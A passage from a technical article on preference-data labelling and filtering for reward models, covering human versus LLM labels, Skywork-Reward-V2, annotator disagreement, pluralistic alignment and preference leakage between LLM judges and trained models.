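The number of starting labels still mattered a lot. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate was 10.4% with 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels, 16.2% with 3.3% and 18.5% with 10%. The starting labels are the only outside information about which responses are better, and the later rounds apply what the model learned from them to new prompts. If the first 2,000 labels contain a consistent mistake, the later rounds cannot correct it. The method also barely improved coding on MT-Bench and made maths worse.

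### Skywork-Reward-V2

The reward model that scored highest in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results came from a much larger project that kept people involved for longer. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used 26 million of them to train a series of reward models.

The first stage covered up to about a million pairs in eight rounds. People checked some labels to create a "gold" set, and a group of LLM judges labelled a larger "silver" set. The system trained a reward model on the silver labels and compared its predictions with the gold labels to find errors. For each gold pair, it then retrieved similar pairs from the pool for the judges to label. It retrieved eight if the reward model gave the correct order a probability $p$ of at most 0.5, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, if the probability was higher.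 A probability of 0.7, for example, meant three pairs. The judges were given examples from the gold set that were similar to the pair they were labelling.

In the second stage, reward models and LLM judges filtered the remaining millions of pairs without new human labels. One of the filters was a reward model trained only on the gold labels, so the human judgments from the first stage still affected which pairs were kept.

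Human curation had the largest effect in a test of the first round. It raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering the new pairs with LLM judges alone raised it by 0.1. Showing the judges similar gold examples added 0.9. In an early version of the project, a model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than the model trained on the starting set.

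Annotators in this project followed written guidelines for each pair, used a search engine to check facts and had LLMs run code, which took more work than a quick choice between two responses. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had information about the task and what to look for, and to 3.2 points with the full procedure. Such a label probably costs more than $0.67, and simpler labels at that price might have brought little benefit.

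Liu and colleagues also relabelled the gold set in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

People working with LLMs created the gold labels, which gives the combined methods an advantage in this comparison. Even so, the comparison suggests that people contribute more on subjective pairs, where they lead LLMs by 13 points rather than 6. On factual questions, maths and code, Liu and colleagues found that LLMs with tools were more efficient than annotators and usually cheaper.

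Flipping labels worked better here than in most of PrefCleanBench. Adding some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The evidence against each label was much stronger than a single judge's opinion, and a check of the flipped pairs found 92% agreement. Liu and colleagues did not verify the flipped data thoroughly, and tested the change on reward models rather than chatbots.

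### Dividing pairs between people and models

A developer could let a judge label the clear pairs and pay people for the close ones. Suppose that a pool has 6,000 clear pairs and 4,000 close ones. The judge labels 95% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones correctly, and people manage 90% and 75%. AI labels cost $0.01 and human labels $0.67:

| Who labels what | Correct labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
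| Judge labels everything | 8,100 | $100 |
| People label a random 4,000, judge labels the rest | 8,220 | $2,740 |
| People label the 4,000 close pairs, judge labels the rest | 8,700 | $2,780 |
| People label everything | 8,400 | $6,700 |

(The third row includes $100 for the judge to score every pair first.)

Sending people the close pairs gives the largest number of correct labels, for less than half the price of labelling everything by hand. Each extra correct label costs about $4.50, compared with $22 when people label random pairs. But the advantage depends on people being more accurate than the judge on the close pairs. If people also get only 60% of them right, as the judge does, the $2,680 spent on human labels adds no correct labels.

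This risk is real because many pairs are close for people too. Liu and colleagues' annotators prioritised objective pairs with little controversy and discarded those they couldn't decide. The best pairs to send to people are those that the scorer can't rank reliably but annotators can. One cheap way to find pairs that a judge ranks unreliably is to swap the order of the responses and see whether its verdict changes. Having two people label a small sample of these pairs would show whether annotators agree on them.

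Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, adding AI labels to a full set of human labels for summaries gave a win rate of 71%, compared with 74% for the human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant. The human labels were already plentiful, so the result may not apply to a developer who can afford only a few.

Human labels can also correct the judge's labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work on combining many biased AI labels with a small amount of human data, with mathematical guarantees for recovering human preferences. For example, suppose a judge prefers the longer response in 60% of a large pool of pairs. If it does so 8 percentage points more often than people do in a random sample, the corrected estimate for people is 52%. The human-labelled sample must be random because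 the judge's errors on close pairs may differ from its errors elsewhere. A developer who sends people mostly close pairs should therefore reserve part of the budget for random ones.

Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data later. Under that plan, the first human labels bought should cover a random sample large enough to show where the AI labels go wrong.

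## What does filtering remove besides noise?

When a scorer disagrees with a human label, the labeller may have made a mistake or may want something different from an answer. Cleaning treats both cases as noise. A quality threshold can also remove whole kinds of prompt. Neither loss is likely to show up in the results if the evaluator tends to prefer the same answers as the scorer.

### A divided preference

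Suppose that 100 people compare a short, blunt answer with a long, cautious one. Sixty prefer the blunt answer and 40 the cautious one, and all of them mean it, so none of the labels is wrong. A developer then removes every label that a scorer contradicts. The scorer gives each answer one score, so it takes the same side all 100 times:

| Labels in the training data | For blunt | For cautious | Best-fitting margin |
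|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 60 | 40 | 0.41 in favour of blunt |
| After cleaning, if the scorer ranks blunt higher | 60 | 0 | No limit, in favour of blunt |
| After cleaning, if the scorer ranks cautious higher | 0 | 40 | No limit, in favour of cautious |

The Bradley-Terry loss on all the labels is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, but with unanimous labels it keeps falling as the margin grows. The case in the last row, where the model learns the minority's view as if everyone held it, is quite possible because many scorers favour long answers. In a real dataset the 100 labels would belong to 100 similar prompts, so nobody would see the split.

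Keeping every label doesn't make the model's behaviour match the split either. In the formula behind DPO, the optimal model's odds of choosing the blunt answer over the cautious one are its starting odds times $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If the odds start even and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal model chooses the blunt answer about 98% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses this kind of sharpening as preference collapse.

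But the full set of labels still contains the split. Other methods can use it, though they can't recover the 40 labels once a developer has deleted them. Research on pluralistic alignment, reviewed in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), treats disagreement as part of what a model should learn. For example, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward functions so that the share of them favouring an answer roughly matches the share of people who do.

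### How much disagreement is legitimate

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several human labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five each. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

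The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted likely causes. One pair could have several:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

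In one study, researchers concluded that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements between annotators. However, the samples were small, and nobody asked the annotators for their reasons, so a careless choice between a long answer and a short one would look like a preference about length.

Anthropic-HH has only one label per pair, so Yeh, Wang and colleagues had three members of their lab relabel 160 pairs (*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, 2024). A majority of the three preferred the rejected response in 25% of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. Only 2% of the disagreements among the three came from labelling mistakes. Most came from subjective prompts (28%), different criteria (29%) or different thresholds for the same criterion (37%).

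The 2% figure doesn't apply to the pairs where the three agreed that the original label was wrong, and mistakes are probably more common there. In one example, a user asks for date ideas other than board games. The chosen response offers to design a board game, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking.

Some disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Having people label a sample twice is a fairly inexpensive way to tell noise from real disagreement, since someone who makes the same unpopular choice both times probably holds that preference.

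On other tasks, people hardly disagree. Nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) rated 300 responses, and the correlation between any two of them averaged 0.967. When annotators agree this closely, a judge that disagrees with them is probably wrong.

### Whether scorers recognise divided pairs

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, looking for narrow reward model margins was no better than guessing at finding divided pairs. Their measure is 1 if every divided pair has a narrower margin than every agreed pair, and about 0.5 for guessing. On MultiPref, a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.49 and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored 0.40. Bradley-Terry models that the team trained scored 0.44 to 0.49 across the two datasets, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

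Divided pairs therefore get margins about as wide as those of agreed pairs, and sometimes wider. This is a problem for cleaning rules based on margins, which treat a wide margin against the label as the clearest sign of an error. On a divided pair, such a margin may only mean that the labeller was in the minority.

Reward models that predict a spread of opinion do somewhat better. One of the team's versions, which predicts a mean and a variance for each response, scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy. Training it requires each annotator's separate label, but the original public release of HelpSteer2 had only combined labels and left out pairs with high disagreement.

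The LLM judge that Zhang and colleagues tried named a winner about as often when annotators were divided over a MultiPref pair (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

Disagreement between several judges may be a better signal. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found, in text-coding tasks, that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that also divided people. Models still tend to agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 preference pairs was over 90% among LLMs and close to 80% among people. When judges compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict 82% of the time, while two people did so 44%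 of the time. But the people rarely chose opposite sides and mostly differed over what counted as a tie.

### Training on the contradicted labels

A direct way to test whether contradicted labels contain information is to train on them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this with PRISM, a dataset of human preferences in conversations about contested topics, using participants from seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa.

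A small general-purpose reward model matched 58.6% of these people's choices. The figure was 64.1% for South Africa and 51.6% for Mexico, so cleaning with this model would delete about 36% of the South African labels and 48% of the Mexican ones. The researchers fine-tuned the model for each country in several ways. This table shows average accuracy on the country's test pairs, and on a subset chosen to represent preferences specific to that country:

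| Training pairs | All test pairs | Country-specific pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only pairs that the general model contradicts | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| The same, with less weight on strong contradictions | 62.7% | 40.6% |

The middle row is weak evidence, because a model trained only on contradictions learns to reverse the general model's rankings whether the labels are sincere or random. The last row is stronger evidence. Training on contradicted labels, weighted so that the strongest contradictions counted least, raised accuracy on all the test pairs from 58.6% to 62.7%. Random errors should not help predict what other people from the same country prefer.

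This method used a third to a half of the data and did about as well as training on all of it. A tuned version reached 63.4%. Oh and colleagues reduced the weight of strong contradictions partly because they are more likely to be errors or outliers, so the result doesn't show that every contradicted label is worth keeping.

Such preferences can also disappear before filtering. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that models can't learn some preferences from labels collected in the usual ways.

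### What a quality threshold does to coverage

A threshold on response quality removes prompts that the available models answer badly. Some of these are hard prompts that a model can learn the most from, as in Chang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment. But when Lee and colleagues trained Llama with DPO, the low-quality region of their data gave worse results than a random sample, so low scores don't reliably identify useful prompts.

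Filtering can also remove safety prompts. In Yeh and colleagues' relabelled sample, both responses were harmful in roughly a tenth of all pairs, which made up 39% of the pairs where annotators judged both responses bad. In one pair, the user asks for help robbing a neighbour's house, and both responses give advice. Dropping such a pair makes sense because neither response should be used as the chosen one, but it also removes a prompt that could help the model learn to refuse. A developer could instead keep the prompt and generate new responses.

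We can only infer how filtering affects rare languages. Suppose 10% of a pool is in Swahili and the scorer marks Swahili responses one standard deviation lower than equally good English ones. If scores follow a bell curve in each language, keeping the top third of the pool keeps 36% of the English prompts and 9% of the Swahili ones, so Swahili's share falls from 10% to under 3%. Keeping the top third within each language would avoid this, and the same approach works for topics or levels of difficulty.

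Filters for well-written prompts also affect some datasets more than others. When Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rate the prompts in their five datasets, it rated 35% of HelpSteer's prompts as average or worse, compared with less than 25% in each of the others. The paper describes HelpSteer as broader in topic and style, so a strict prompt filter would remove the largest share of prompts from one of the more varied datasets. Vague prompts are common in real use, and a model that never trains on them may not learn to ask what the user means. No experiment described here tests whether this happens.

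### Preference leakage

Training data and evaluations often come from the same family of models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) measured how much this inflates results. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each model's answers, then had the same three models judge the copies against each other. They repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B.

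Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on model $i$'s answers. The leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students, it averaged 23.6% over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The team then varied the relationship between the judge and the source of the data:

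| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Answers from the judge itself | 23.6% |
| Answers from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Answers from a close relative (such as GPT-4o, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 8.9% |
| Answers from a more distant relative (with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge) | 2.8% |
| Preference labels from the judge itself, used for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to preference selection, because the students first learned from human-written answers and the judge only labelled pairs of responses. Leakage was much weaker when a student learned from the judge's choices than when it copied the judge's writing. A score of 5.2% still corresponds to a win rate of about 53% when two students are equally good, a shift as large as many of the gains that selection methods report. Li and colleagues didn't test a scorer that selects pairs without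 labelling them, so the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

It is also unknown what else filtering removes when it uses reference-based scores, such as Lee and colleagues' similarity to GPT-4o's answers. The model isn't trained on the references themselves, but it is trained on responses chosen partly for resembling them, which could pass on more of GPT-4o's style than labels alone would.

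Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, at −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Neither judge may have been biased, but two judges with the same preferences would also score near zero, because the formula measures only how much their verdicts differ. A judge from another developer is therefore not necessarily independent.

The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the judges were responding to features such as style and formatting. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths.

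### Remedies in evaluation

The simplest remedy is to use an evaluator unrelated to any model that wrote references, labelled pairs or selected them. This is hard to guarantee, since developers rarely disclose what they trained their models on. A developer could evaluate with two judges, one related to the scorer and one apparently not. If most of the gain disappears with the second judge, the result depends heavily on the first judge's preferences.

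Correcting for length and making formatting uniform each remove part of a shared taste. Calibration can also help. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model's response than the other one. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples cut this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias slightly increased the difference, to 18.3 points.

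Human checks also have limits. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that an assertive tone skews people's perception of how many factual errors an answer contains. Checking against the majority can hide a minority's view. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a statistical test of whether a judge can stand in for human annotators. In its simulations of two groups with different opinions, a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. Reporting results by group would show whether a filter has helped one group at the expense of another.

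Ability tests, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to run, depend little on taste. They can also reveal models whose win rates rise as their abilities fall, as happened in some of the online DPO runs. But they don't measure whether a model has become too blunt for 40% of its users.

Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use an LLM judge. They found that 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench involved a disagreement over whether to comply or refuse. The benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time, which penalises a model that consistently refuses such prompts. Removing them makes the general score fairer, but it also removes the cases in which a one-sided model would stand out, so these prompts would be more useful as a separate test.

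### The case for filtering

Defenders of filtering can reply that much of what it removes is bad by anyone's standard. People found both responses bad in a quarter of the relabelled Anthropic-HH pairs. Removing data by majority vote improved Yeh and Li's Llama-3-8B according to both an outside reward model and GPT-4o, and models trained on Djuhera and colleagues' first filtered mixture held up on ability benchmarks. One shared taste is unlikely to explain all of these results.

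There is also a moral argument for removing some sincere preferences. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism of training on a single averaged preference, but would accommodate different values only above an objective minimum standard. The model would not have to follow the preference of a labeller who sincerely prefers the response with better burglary advice.

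These arguments are strongest for pairs in which both responses are harmful or false. They give much less support for deleting a label that reflects a preference for short answers. Average rewards and benchmark scores would barely change if such labels were lost. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure how many good labels their methods remove, and some pairs that their majority vote flagged had correct labels.

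A developer can estimate how many of the labels the scorer contradicts are mistakes by giving a few hundred of those pairs to new annotators, without showing them the original label or the score. If the labels are mostly mistakes, nearly all the new annotators should agree with the scorer. If 40% agree with the original labels, the filter is probably deleting many real preferences, along with some pairs that are too close to call.
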